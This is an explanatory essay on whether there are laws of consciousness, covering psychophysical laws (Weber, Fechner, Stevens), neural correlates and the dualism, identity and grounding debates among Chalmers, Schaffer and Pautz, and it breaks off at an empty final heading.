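# Laws of consciousness and what a science of conscious experience would have to discover

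## Conscious experience, reports and the idea of a law

Laws of consciousness, if there are any, are general principles that connect the physical condition of a system, or the work its parts do, with what the system experiences. The search for measurable principles of this kind began in the nineteenth century with experiments on the senses, and psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers continue it today. Suppose a surgeon replaced part of a person's visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that handles sight, with a device made of another material that took in the same signals as the old tissue and sent out the same signals at the same moments. The person would still sort ripe tomatoes from green ones and call the ripe ones red. A law of consciousness could tell us whether the person's experience had changed, and whether red still looked the same to them.

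Watching the patient will not settle this, because the device does not change the patient's behaviour. Taking the device apart could settle it only if the surgeon already knew whether the look of red depends on what a part of the brain is made of, the work it does, or some mixture of the two. That knowledge would have to be general enough to hold for a kind of brain that nobody has yet built or examined. In other sciences, people call such knowledge a law.

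### The terms of the question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists many uses of the word "conscious". For example, a person may count as conscious because they are awake or aware of themselves, and a mental state may count as conscious because its content is available to guide what the person does. The use that matters here comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who proposed in 1974 that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature. Conscious experience, in this sense, is what it is like for a subject to see, hurt, taste or feel, as distinct from what the subject does or says. It includes the taste of a wine but not the remark that it must be a Merlot.

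Nobody can inspect another person's taste of wine, so researchers work from reports. A report is any behaviour, such as speech or a button press, from which researchers infer what a subject experiences. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (S. S. Stevens, 1958) describes an experiment in which a pigeon learned to peck one key when it could see a target and another when the target was too dim to see. The pecks controlled the target's brightness, so the bird traced its own visual threshold as its eyes adapted to the dark. Recording more pecks cannot settle whether they are evidence of an experience or only of light and the bird's trained responses to it.

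The functional organisation of a system is the pattern of causal relations among its inputs, inner states and outputs, described at a stated level of detail. For example, an alarm clock that runs on a spring and one that runs on a battery both let the owner set an hour, keep track of the time, and ring when the hour arrives. At that level of description they have the same functional organisation, and the spring and the battery are engineering details, meaning features of how a function is physically carried out that could differ without changing the function at that level. If the description also mentions a wheel that swings to and fro several times a second, the swing becomes part of the organisation, and the battery clock may no longer have the same organisation. The same applies to brains. The chemical that carries a signal from one nerve cell to the next is an engineering detail if the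 description covers only which cells excite which, but it may stop being one if the description covers how quickly the signal fades.

Philosophers say that one set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The total weight of a bag of groceries supervenes on the weights of the items in it, because the total cannot change unless some item's weight does, although different groceries can add up to the same total. Many researchers assume that experience supervenes on something physical. David Gamez states this assumption explicitly in *From Correlates to Theories of Consciousness* and concludes that any duplicate of the physical conditions linked to a conscious state, at any place or time, must go with an identical conscious state. The question about the surgeon's device is then whether experience supervenes on functional organisation alone, at some level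 of detail, or also on engineering details.

### Three laws of sensation

Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to the sensations they produce, has the longest record of stating laws about experience in numbers. Ernst Weber, a nineteenth-century German physiologist, asked people to compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines, and found that the smallest difference they could notice was a constant fraction of the weight or length they started from. In symbols:

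ΔI / I = k

Here I is the intensity of the stimulus, ΔI is the just noticeable difference (the smallest change a person can detect), and k is a constant for each sense. In the encyclopedia entry *Psychophysics*, Joseph C. Stevens puts k, when conditions are good, at roughly 0.01 for the brightness of a light, 0.02 for the loudness of a sound and 0.2 for saltiness. A cook who has put 10 grams of salt in a pot of soup must therefore add about 2 more grams before a taster notices, and one who has put in 20 grams must add about 4.

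Measuring ΔI takes some care because a person's sensitivity drifts from one trial to the next. In one standard procedure, an observer compares a fixed standard with each of several other stimuli many times, judging whether each is greater or smaller. ΔI is then the difference between the intensity that the observer calls greater on half of the trials and the intensity that the observer calls greater on three-quarters of them. The value of the constant therefore depends partly on a convention. For loudness and brightness, the ratio holds over at least 99.9 per cent of the range of intensities, but it fails near the absolute threshold, the faintest level a person can detect.

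Weber himself went no further than this. As Dzhafarov and Colonius point out in discussing the origins of psychophysics, what carries the name of Weber's law was an empirical generalisation. It was Gustav Fechner who built a mathematical theory in the style of physics on top of it. Fechner, in *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), combined Weber's ratio with a principle about very small changes: a tiny increase in sensation is proportional to the tiny increase in the stimulus that brings it about. Writing S for the magnitude of the sensation and c for a constant, the two together give

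dS = c · dI / I

Adding up all the small steps from the threshold I₀ upwards, which is to say integrating, gives Fechner's logarithmic law:

S = c · log(I / I₀)

Fechner illustrated the point with a table of logarithms. Going from 10 to 11 raises the logarithm by about 0.041, and so does going from 100 to 110 or from 1,000 to 1,100. Equal ratios of stimulus produce equal steps of sensation, so each doubling of a light's intensity adds the same amount of perceived brightness. The formula gives a sensation of zero at the threshold and negative values below it, which Fechner took to stand for unconscious sensations.

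Fechner built the scale of sensation from just noticeable differences, so nobody had to judge how bright anything looked. He assumed that each difference is an equal step in felt magnitude, an assumption Joseph Stevens calls powerful but questionable. It does not follow from Weber's ratio, because a 1 per cent change could be barely noticeable in both a dazzling light and a dim one, yet be a bigger jump in brightness in the dazzling one. Something similar seems to be true of loudness. Tones of 100 and 101 sones, a unit of felt loudness, differ twice as much in loudness as tones of 1 and 1.5 sones, but according to S. S. Stevens listeners would confuse the first pair more often.

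By the 1930s researchers on hearing had noticed that the logarithmic law did not match what listeners said when asked to compare loudnesses. S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, made the direct question into a method. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter presents stimuli of various fixed strengths in an irregular order, and the observer gives each a number in proportion to how strong it seems. If one tone gets a 10 and the next seems three times as loud, it gets a 30. When Stevens plotted the logarithm of these numbers against the logarithm of the physical intensity, the points fell close to a straight line, which means that the relation is a power function:

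S = kI^a

The constant k only sets the units (it is not Weber's k). The exponent a is the slope of the line, and it varies from sense to sense. Under this law, equal ratios of stimulus correspond to equal ratios of sensation, whereas under Fechner's law they correspond to equal differences in sensation.

How quickly sensation grows with intensity depends heavily on the exponent a. If the intensity doubles, the sensation goes from kI^a to k(2I)^a, so it grows by a factor of 2^a whatever the starting point. For the brightness of a small patch of light seen by an eye adapted to the dark, a is about 0.33 and 2^0.33 is about 1.26, so twice the light looks only about a quarter brighter. For an electric current through the fingers, a is about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the sensation about 11.3 times as strong. Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents*, a teaching table, lists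 the same two exponents. The formula also implies that a light must become about eight times as intense to look twice as bright, while a rise of about 22 per cent in current is enough to make a shock feel twice as strong.

It is unclear how seriously to take the exponents. Poulton (1967), in *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents*, compared the exponents for 21 kinds of sensation with the range of stimuli Stevens's laboratory had used for each, and found that wider ranges tended to go with smaller exponents. The rank correlation was −0.60, and Poulton concluded that the choice of range accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in the exponents. Four of the 21 cases show the pattern. The last column gives the range raised to the power of the exponent.

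| Sensation | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus | Range of stimuli used | Implied range of sensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.33 | × 1.26 | 1,000,000-fold | about 95-fold |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | × 2.00 | 28-fold | 28-fold |
| Heaviness | 1.45 | × 2.73 | 10-fold | about 28-fold |
| Electric shock | 3.5 | × 11.31 | 3-fold | about 47-fold |

The physical ranges differ by a factor of more than 300,000 and the implied ranges of sensation by a factor of less than four. This suggests that observers may spread a similar span of numbers over whatever range the experimenter gives them. Differences between the senses could also explain the pattern, since the eye must somehow compress a million-fold range of light, and no experimenter could give volunteers a million-fold range of current. But Poulton notes that studies that varied the range within a single sense also point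 to an effect of range on the exponent, which differences between the senses would not explain. Poulton also asked 305 people to give a number to the strongest sensation of some kind that they could experience, such as the brightest light or the most severe shock. Their answers barely correlated with the exponents (+0.15).

Cross-modality matching, however, tests the power law without asking observers for numbers. An observer squeezes a hand-held gauge until the effort feels as strong as, for example, the brightness of a light. If both sensations follow power laws, the force of the squeeze should be a power function of the light's intensity. Its exponent should be the exponent for brightness divided by the one for handgrip, which is 0.33 divided by 1.7, or about 0.19. Joseph Stevens reports that experiments with handgrip and nine other kinds of sensation confirmed such predictions within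 experimental error. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the form of the law than for any particular exponent.

### What lies between the stimulus and the report

S. S. Stevens accurately described psychophysics as the study of how the response depends on the stimulus. Its equations leave out the brain activity in between, and the values of S, for sensation, come entirely from what observers say or do. The same data can therefore be interpreted in more than one way. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) contrasts Fechner, who thought the constant ratio in Weber's law showed how perception grows, with Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who thought it showed how people judge one sensation against another. If Wundt was right, the sensations themselves might grow in some other way.

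Fechner wrote that a stimulus causes a sensation only indirectly, by setting off bodily processes on which the sensation depends. He separated outer psychophysics, which relates sensation to stimulus, from inner psychophysics, which would relate sensation to the bodily processes that directly underlie it. He expected the logarithmic law to hold without exception in the inner domain, and thought it would prove as important for mind and body as the law of gravity is for the planets. He admitted that these were only opinions and expectations, still to be confirmed.

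An early attempt at the inner kind of measurement used a nerve that carries taste signals from the tongue through the middle ear, where a surgeon can reach it. Borg, Diamant and colleagues (1967), in *The relation between neural and perceptual intensity*, recorded the nerve's electrical response while solutions of citric acid, sugar or salt passed over the tongue, and compared it with the patients' estimates of how strong the solutions tasted. The response and the estimates rose together very closely, though only three patients supplied such data. Because the nerve is an early stage on the route to the brain, the result shows that the law's curve is already present at the periphery, but not which later activity goes with the taste itself. A law that could help with the surgeon's device would have to be about that later activity.

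The other gap concerns creatures that cannot describe what they feel. Many of them approximately follow Weber's law. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes* (Worsley, Schroeder and Dixit, 2025) pooled 40 data sets from 29 species, from roundworms and insects to birds and mammals. It measured how far an animal's ability to tell two stimuli apart depends on their overall magnitude, on a scale where 0 means that only the absolute difference matters and 1 means that Weber's law holds exactly. The average was 0.96. If following Weber's law were a sign of experience, these results would be evidence that even roundworms have experiences.

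The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food using receptors that become less responsive as the nutrient concentration rises. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that its responses follow the same logarithmic pattern that Fechner proposed for the senses. *Predicting Chemical Environments of Bacteria from Receptor Signaling* finds that Weber's law holds for these cells within certain ranges of concentration, much as it holds for people within certain ranges of brightness. Few people would conclude that a bacterium tastes anything. Responding to ratios helps any sensor cope with widely varying inputs, so the shape of the response curve cannot distinguish a system that has experiences from one that merely reacts. Distinguishing them would require a different kind of law, one that ties experience to what happens inside the system.

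### What a law adds to a correlation

The usual starting point for a law of that kind is a neural correlate: brain activity that regularly accompanies a given experience. Gamez compares a collection of such correlates to an endless list of the positions of the planets. Astronomers wanted a compact theory from which they could calculate where a planet would be at any moment, and a science of consciousness needs something similar, because there are far too many possible experiences to study one at a time. Gamez gives an invented example. Suppose researchers find a nerve cell whose rate of firing, r, goes up and down with the intensity, i, of a point of red light in a person's experience, and suppose the data fit the equation

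ln(r) = 2i

When the cell fires 7 times a second, the red should have an intensity of 0.97 (on a scale that the researchers would have to define), and when the red has an intensity of 1.5, the cell should fire 20 times a second. Unlike a list of past observations, the equation also covers cases outside the original data. For example, an intensity of 2 would need about 55 firings a second, which an experimenter can test.

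A statement can be general and true and still not be a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the statement that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter with the same statement about uranium spheres. Both are presumably true without exception. The first is true by accident, since nobody has happened to gather that much gold. The second is arguably a law, because that much uranium in one place would start a chain reaction long before the sphere was complete. Philosophers mark the difference with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. For example, someone with unlimited resources who tried to build both spheres could complete only the gold one.

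Support for counterfactuals comes in degrees, however, and an example in *Laws, Scientific* is closely relevant to the replaced brain part. A car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends in a regular way on how far the driver presses the pedal. This regularity supports some counterfactuals, since we can use it to work out how fast the car would have gone had the driver pressed harder. But it depends on the particular engine, so we can't use it to work out how fast the car would go with a different one. A regularity found in ordinary human brains could easily be of this type. It might hold for every light, sound and taste an experimenter presents, but fail once someone replaces part of the brain with a different material.

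Correlations from ordinary brains cannot rule this out by themselves, because so many things occur together in them. Gamez gives the example of a pattern of neural activity that occurs whenever a subject has a certain experience. Blood is also present every time. To show that the pattern is sufficient without the blood, a researcher would have to observe the two together, each without the other, and neither, and find out in each case whether the subject had the experience. The same goes for the cells that support and feed the neurons, the brain's electrical fields, and the neurons themselves as opposed to their firing pattern. Some of those combinations never occur in a healthy person, and producing them artificially raises doubts about whether the subject's words still count as a report.

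### Strict laws and hedged laws

Many laws have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* contrasts the traditional picture of a physical law, which is strict (true everywhere, without exception) and supports counterfactuals, with the laws of biology, psychology and economics, which hold only "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal. For example, when demand for a product rises, its price rises, provided that competition is perfect and the supply stays constant. PhilPapers' *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives the example that haemoglobin binds oxygen, though in a smoky room some of it will be carrying carbon monoxide.

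The clause can empty a law of content. "Brightness grows as the cube root of intensity, other things being equal" means little if "other things" are whatever went wrong in the experiments that came out differently. Researchers can avoid this by naming the other things. Psychophysicists have done so for the failure of the power law near the threshold, where replacing I with I − I₀, the amount by which the stimulus exceeds its threshold value, improves the fit. They have also done so for eyes adapted to different levels of light, by measuring how k, I₀ and the exponent change. They have had less success with animals. In the data of Worsley and colleagues, the average fits Weber's law almost exactly, but only 13 of the 40 data sets individually come close to it, and in three of them discrimination improved as the stimuli got larger. Neither the sense that the animals used nor the type of task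 explained the spread. Weber's law for animals therefore still needs the clause, and nobody can yet say fully which conditions it covers.

Exceptions did not trouble Fechner. He noted that planets also deviate slightly from Kepler's laws, and that astronomers would be foolish to give up the laws for that reason. The comparison is a good one, because Kepler's laws are approximate only because the planets pull on one another, and Newton's theory explains both the laws and the deviations. Fechner hoped that psychophysics would work the same way. The outer law would sometimes fail because stimuli do not always excite the nervous system in proportion to their strength, but the inner law, about the nervous process itself, would always hold.

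Suppose neuroscientists establish that in a normal human brain, other things being equal, a certain pattern of activity accompanies an experience of red. This law would not apply to the patient whose new piece of cortex is silicon, because that patient's brain is not normal and other things are not equal. A law could settle the case if its conditions specified either the pattern or the living tissue, and if it held wherever those conditions were met. It could be a basic law of nature or a consequence of other laws.

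Such a law would be hard to state even with all the data in hand. Biologists recognise a neuron partly by its location, and Gamez asks whether a cell would still be a neuron if somebody removed its nucleus, gave it a chrome skeleton and raised its resting voltage to 100 volts (the usual figure is less than a tenth of a volt). Physicists have definitions they could use to decide whether a strange object contains carbon, but biologists have no comparable definition of "neuron". Until they do, a law that uses the word can't be applied to the surgeon's device.

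## Whether the laws would be fundamental, derived or replaced by identities

A rough definition of "neuron" is good enough for much of biology, and a law about neurons could be useful even if it left a few cases unclear. But physicists expect the basic laws of nature to use simple and exact terms. The terms a law of consciousness may use therefore depend partly on whether it is a basic law or follows from basic laws. Alternatively, experiences may simply be brain states, in which case no law would link the two. Nobody looks for a law linking lightning to electrical discharges in the atmosphere, since lightning is one of those discharges.

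### Experience as a basic feature of the world

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 1995 that the basic laws of nature include psychophysical laws, which link physical or functional conditions to experiences.

Chalmers argues that science can explain an ability, such as reporting what one sees, by finding the mechanism that performs it. For reporting, this is the mechanism that retrieves the information and produces the words. Finding it explains the ability, because having the ability just means having some mechanism that does the job. Experience seems different, because someone who knew every mechanism by which the brain sorts red things from green ones could still ask why the sorting comes with an experience of red. Chalmers calls this the hard problem of consciousness and concludes that the physical facts alone do not entail the facts about experience.

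Philosophers often make the same point with a zombie, an imagined creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Chalmers thinks that we can conceive of a zombie without contradiction, but that zombies are not naturally possible, meaning that the actual laws of nature don't allow them. The psychophysical laws would give any physical duplicate of a person the same experiences.

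Chalmers models his proposal on electromagnetism. Nineteenth-century physicists could not explain electricity and magnetism with the laws of mechanics, so Maxwell and others added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to the list of basic things. Chalmers wants to add experience in the same way. Physics would still determine how every particle moves, and therefore what a brain does, while new psychophysical laws would determine what experience goes with that activity. He calls this position naturalistic dualism.

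Chalmers also suggested three principles that such a theory might contain. According to one of them, the principle of structural coherence, the structure of a person's experience matches the structure of the information directly available to guide their behaviour and speech. For example, colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness, and the visual system analyses light along three dimensions. A scientist who understood this processing could work out which colours look alike to someone, but Chalmers admits that the scientist could not work out what red itself is like.

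According to the principle of organisational invariance, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. In Chalmers's example, a functional duplicate of a brain, with a silicon chip in place of each neuron, would feel whatever the original feels. He supports the principle with thought experiments in which chips gradually replace the neurons. If he is right, red still looks the same to the patient with the surgeon's device, as long as the device copies the old tissue in enough detail.

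Chalmers does not regard either principle as basic, because both use high-level notions, such as "organisation", that he thinks do not belong in a fundamental law. His candidate for a basic law is the double-aspect principle, according to which information has a physical aspect and an experiential one. Information in this sense exists wherever a system can be in different states and the differences affect what happens next. A thermostat has much less of it than a brain. Chalmers leaves open whether all information has an experiential aspect. If it does, even a thermostat might have some extremely simple experience. He describes the principle as more of an idea than a theory, and it does not yet specify which information goes with which experience. On his account, the principle that would settle the surgeon's question would have to be derived from a more basic law, which nobody has yet done.

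### The missing physical term

Decades before Chalmers's proposal, Smart objected to basic laws of this kind in *Sensations and brain processes* (1959). He could not believe that a basic law of nature would mention arrangements of billions of neurons. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but about simple things, such as whatever particles they then took to be the smallest. He also disliked what philosophers call nomological danglers, which are states that laws of nature bring about but that have no effects themselves. Smart thought laws that produced such states had "a queer 'smell' to them".

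A smell is not much of an argument, but Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, built one out of it. The worked example is pain. C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry warnings of injury towards the spinal cord, and philosophers have long used their firing as a stand-in for whatever physical state really goes with pain. (The stand-in is a poor one, since people can feel pain in a limb that they have lost.) A naturalistic dualist might then propose that it is a fundamental law that anything with firing C-fibres is in pain. If L means "it is a fundamental law that" and ∀x means "for every x", the proposal is

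L ∀x (C-fibres fire in x → x is in pain)

Schaffer objects to what is on the left. He does not object to the word "pain" on the right, because doing so would simply assume that dualism is false.

1. The physical term in a fundamental psychophysical law must be sufficiently natural. It can't be a high-level property or a long list of very different alternatives.
2. The physical term must also go together with the experiences of human beings.
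3. Nothing meets both conditions.
4. If nothing meets both conditions, nothing can fill the physical slot in the law.
5. If nothing can fill the slot, there are no fundamental psychophysical laws.
6. So there are no fundamental psychophysical laws.

Hardly anyone would dispute that the conclusion follows if the two conditions conflict, so the argument depends on whether the conditions are right and whether they really do conflict.

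Schaffer supports the demand for a natural term with an example from quantum mechanics. In John von Neumann's version of the theory, a quantum state changes in a special way whenever somebody makes a measurement. Many physicists now reject this version, partly because measurement seems too complicated and large-scale for a basic law. Physicists would be even less willing to accept a theory in which the special change happened whenever somebody's visual cortex became active. The rule against derived quantities is not absolute. Schaffer acknowledges that Newton's F = ma includes total force, which is a sum of other forces, and acceleration, which is a rate of change of a rate of change. But these quantities are exact and closely related to the basic ones, while the firing of a nerve fibre is related to them much more distantly.

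A dualist could try to get rid of "C-fibres" by listing every arrangement of particles that amounts to a firing C-fibre. Calling the arrangements R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the law becomes

L ∀x (x is in R₁ or R₂ or R₃ or … → x is in pain)

Every term on the left now belongs to basic physics, but the list is enormous, because no two people in pain have their particles in the same places. The arrangements on the list also have little in common at the level of particles. A researcher who found that R₁ goes with pain would have no reason to expect the same of R₂ without already knowing that both were cases of C-fibre firing, the high-level property that the list was supposed to replace. Splitting the list into a separate law for each arrangement makes each law simpler, but there would be a huge number of laws and no explanation of why all the arrangements led to pain.

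Going down to single particles solves the problem of naturalness and creates another. Schaffer imagines a law on which everything with one unit of negative charge is in pain:

L ∀x (x has unit negative charge → x is in pain)

Physicists could not object to the law's left-hand side, but the law is about electrons and leaves a person's headache unexplained. To get from the pains of electrons to human pain, the dualist would need further laws about how tiny experiences combine, and those laws would have to mention the complicated arrangements that occur in brains. If the dualist says instead that the tiny experiences necessarily add up to the headache, with no further law, a physicalist can fairly ask why particles without experiences could not add up to one in the same way.

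### Two replies

Adam Pautz is also critical of dualism but doubts that the condition on natural terms is as firm as Schaffer needs. *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream* (Pautz 2020) describes a world with a basic law that any system reaching a certain complex organisation is annihilated. This world is odd but does not seem impossible. If high-level basic laws are possible, the claim must be that our world happens not to have any, and Pautz knows of no specific evidence for that. That leaves Smart's original thought that we should presume nature to be simple and uniform until we have reason to think otherwise.

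The presumption deserves some weight, since physicists have found many basic laws and none of them refers to nerves. But they found those laws by studying how matter moves, not experience, so their record is a weaker guide to what a law about experience would look like.

Chalmers accepts that basic laws should be simple. In a 1996 book that Schaffer quotes, he wrote that it would be odd for the universe to have fundamental laws connecting complex functional organisations to experiences, and that he expected such connections to follow from simpler laws. He suggested that these simpler laws might link experience to information. If physics is fundamentally about information, as the physicist John Wheeler proposed, such a law could relate experience to something basic and still cover human beings.

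Schaffer tests this reply on integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed. The theory measures how far a system's information forms a unified whole, and represents the character of an experience as a shape in an abstract space. Suppose the shape for pain is a pyramid. In a physics of information, the basic facts are about single bits, each of which is on or off. Whether a brain has a pyramid depends on how a vast number of bits affect one another, so "pyramid" is as far from the basic level as "C-fibre firing" was. Chalmers's reply therefore needs a property that is both simple and closely connected to human experience, and he has said only what general kind of property it would be.

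None of this helps decide whether the surgeon's device preserves the look of red, because "living neuron" and "detector of injury" are both high-level terms, and Schaffer's argument excludes both from fundamental laws.

### Identities in place of laws

Smart's own solution was to do without the laws. He asked why sensations should not just be brain processes of a certain sort. Pautz calls the modern version identity physicalism and explains it with an example borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis, a picture made of black and white pixels, some of which form a smiling face. Once the pixels are in place, no law of nature is needed to produce the face, because the face is just pixels in that arrangement. Identity physicalists think everything in our world, including experience, relates to basic physics in the same way.

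Pain gets worse as certain neurons in the cortex fire faster. A dualist holds that a law connects the pain with the rate of firing. An identity physicalist who takes pain to be that firing holds that only one thing is increasing, so a patient who complains that the pain is getting worse is unknowingly describing a faster firing rate. This view also explains how pain can make someone pull a hand off a stove, because the firing causes the movement.

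Researchers would have to discover identities between experiences and brain processes by experiment, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers distinguishes the view that relies on such identities from a more radical materialism, which holds that once scientists have explained what a person can do and say, nothing is left to explain. Those who rely on a discovered identity accept that "pain" and "neural firing" express different concepts, but argue that both refer to the same thing.

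Pautz finds identity physicalism beautifully simple but doubts that it is true of experience, partly because of an argument about colours. If you move from a shade of red to another shade almost exactly like it, and keep taking such steps, you will only ever reach colours, never the sound of a trumpet. But by changing neural activity a little at a time, one could turn the pattern that goes with seeing red into the pattern that goes with hearing a trumpet. If colours differ from neural patterns in this way, they can't be neural patterns. An identity physicalist could reasonably answer that the argument relies on how colours seem to us, and that introspection may not show us everything about them. But this answer means accepting that we are badly wrong about something that seems obvious.

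Even a proven identity would not by itself settle the surgeon's case. Identity physicalists can say that seeing red is a functional state, which the new device preserves, or a state of living tissue, which it may not preserve.

### Necessary dependence and the T-shirt

Schaffer prefers a position between dualism and identity, which he calls ground physicalism. One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first and must hold if the first does. For example, he says an organism's chemistry grounds the fact that it is alive. On this view, pain is distinct from neural activity but necessarily depends on it, so zombies could not exist in any possible world. The missing term is no longer a problem, because links between levels are supposed to contain high-level terms.

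Pautz replies with an argument about T-shirts. Chalmers had remarked in 1996 that physicists want basic laws simple enough to print on the front of a T-shirt, and that a theory of consciousness should aim for the same. Dualists may not be able to manage it. They need a principle for pains, another for smells, another for colours and so on, and Robert Adams has argued that experiences are too varied for any compact system to cover them. Even in a favourable case, the dualist's list would begin with something like this:

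- A firing rate of R in the relevant part of the cortex brings about, by a law of nature, a pain of intensity f(R).

The ground physicalist's list would begin like this:

- A firing rate of R in the relevant part of the cortex grounds a pain of intensity f(R).

The same goes for smells and colours. Each of the dualist's principles has an equally long counterpart on the other list. To show that the change of wording simplifies nothing, Pautz imagines a maverick who claims that the first moment of the universe grounds every later moment. If physics needs three basic laws to describe how the universe changes, the maverick still needs three principles, and nobody would call the maverick's physics simpler.

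Schaffer has argued elsewhere that only the basic items in a theory count against it, and that whatever they ground does not. Pautz finds this hard to believe. Suppose someone who hallucinates a tomato is aware of a red, round, non-physical object. If that object makes a theory more complicated when a law of nature produces it, it should make the theory just as complicated when a brain state grounds it.

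Pautz seems to be right about the number of principles, and Schaffer concedes that ground physicalists have a serious T-shirt problem of their own. Schaffer can still point out that the link between brain and experience looks more like the link between chemistry and life than like a law of physics. It holds within one organism at one time, whereas the laws of physics describe how whole systems change. Pautz answers that a few general principles could cover mountains, holes and the rest of nature without mentioning experience, which would still need its own list of principles.

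| View | How pain relates to its physical correlate | Could the correlate occur without pain? | Basic principles needed beyond physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic dualism | A law of nature connects them | Only if the laws were different | Yes |
| Ground physicalism | Pain necessarily depends on it | No | Yes, as many as dualism on Pautz's count |
| Identity physicalism | They are the same state | No | None |

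### Davidson's case against strict laws

In "Mental Events" (1970), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no strict laws, basic or derived, link the mental to the physical. His reasons concern how we work out what people think. Suppose a woman carries an umbrella on a dry morning. She may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sunshine and be returning the umbrella to a friend. To decide, we look for the combination of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of everything she says and does, assuming she is broadly rational. Nothing in physics corresponds to this assumption, since a neuron's state doesn't have to be reasonable in light of the states of other neurons.

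A strict law would tie a particular belief to a particular brain state, whatever else was true of the person. We might then have to attribute to someone a belief that made the rest of their thinking incoherent. Davidson concluded that mental and physical descriptions are governed by standards too different for strict laws to connect them, although rough generalisations with exceptions are possible.

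Davidson still held that each mental event is a physical event. Beliefs and desires cause bodily movements, and he thought that wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. Since no strict law uses mental terms, the mental event must also have a physical description that the law does use. But no law links kinds of thought to kinds of physical event, so these identities between individual events would not help the surgeon, who needs to know what to expect from a new kind of brain part.

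The argument has much less force for sensations. A headache does not have to be reasonable given a person's other headaches, and nobody withdraws the claim that someone is in pain because the pain fits badly with their opinions. Davidson's reasoning was about states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, so it leaves room for strict laws about pain or how bright a light looks. It partly applies to experiences that involve beliefs, such as dread before an exam.

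When an observer in one of Stevens's experiments rates a tone's loudness as 30, the number depends on how loud the tone seems, but also on how the observer understands the instructions and what they are trying to do. Poulton found that the exponents in Stevens's power law vary with the range of stimuli, as one would expect if judgement plays such a part. A strict law linking brain states to words may therefore be unattainable, even if one linking brain states to sensations is not. Researchers would then have to establish the law for sensations using reports, which follow only laws that allow exceptions.

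### Whether the laws would change physics

Chalmers's laws leave physics unchanged. But if physical causes fully explain why a person pulls a hand off a hot stove, a pain distinct from those causes seems to have no effect on the movement. The view that experiences have physical causes but no physical effects is called epiphenomenalism, and the psychologist William James attacked it in 1879.

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, revives James's argument. Our feelings look well designed for survival, since aversions appear to steer us away from harm and attractions towards what we need. If feelings have no effects, natural selection can't have favoured creatures with the right ones. A creature that felt delight when it burned itself would have pulled away just as quickly as one that felt pain, and left just as many offspring.

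A dualist could answer that the laws attach pain to whatever brain state makes a creature avoid things, so selection for that state brings pain with it. But it would then be a coincidence that the laws attach pain to that state, because they could equally have attached delight to it. Identity physicalists avoid this problem because they hold that pain is the brain state that causes the avoidance.

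Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thinks the argument gives some reason to expect new dynamical laws (laws about how physical states change over time) in which consciousness plays a part. He puts the probability that such laws exist at 0.2, and the probability that they would make an effective "consciousness meter" possible at 0.15. The tests he lists include searches for unexpected outputs from quantum computers, experiments on living organisms, and experiments in which widely separated people directly observe the results of linked quantum measurements. He also mentions models in which consciousness makes quantum states collapse, with a mathematical measure of consciousness determining when.

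Laws of this kind would make the surgeon's question easier to answer. If experience affects how matter behaves, a device without experience might send slightly different signals from the tissue it replaced, and sensitive enough instruments could detect the difference. Kent admits, though, that ordinary physics describes living creatures very well and that nobody has seen a dramatic anomaly, so any new effects must be very subtle. He also says he is still struggling to sketch a model that would explain why our experiences suit our needs.

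The physicist Sean Carroll argued against such laws in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), a reply to the philosopher Philip Goff. He relies on the Core Theory, which combines the standard model of particle physics with gravity in its weak, everyday form. Experiments have confirmed the theory for interactions that transfer up to about 10¹¹ electron volts of energy, and the chemical reactions in a living body involve less than 10². For brains to fall outside the theory's range, physicists would have to be wrong about that range by a factor of more than a billion. The theory makes a definite prediction for any brain, however complicated, and Carroll argues that one must either accept the prediction or change the theory.

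He shows what a change might look like. In quantum mechanics the probability of a result a depends only on a number ψₐ, the amplitude for that result:

p(a) = |ψₐ|²

Someone who wanted consciousness to make a difference could replace this with

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

where Mₐ stands for some mental feature of the situation. Carroll allows that such a rule could alter the rates of chemical reactions in a brain without ever showing up in experiments on unconscious equipment. But its supporters would have to say what M is, how it changes over time and what the function f is.

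Carroll and Kent disagree less about the evidence than about how far to trust quantum theory. Carroll's comparison of energies assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework for brains, while Kent has separate reasons, to do with measurement and gravity, for suspecting that quantum theory is incomplete. The collapse models that Kent mentions provide some of the precision that Carroll asks for. But no anomaly has been observed, so the case for new laws rests mainly on James's argument, which will not persuade anyone who thinks that pain is a brain state.

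Carroll is equally critical of views on which mental features change nothing, because he can't see what such features would explain. Some opponents reply that they never aimed to explain behaviour. Panpsychists believe that the basic constituents of matter have experiences, and Goff, in *What physicists get wrong about consciousness*, presents panpsychism as an interpretation of physics rather than a competitor to it. Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues that the universe as a whole could have mental properties that explain why it is orderly, without any change to the known laws. Both proposals avoid a conflict with physics, but neither makes predictions that experiments could test.

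### The mapping problem

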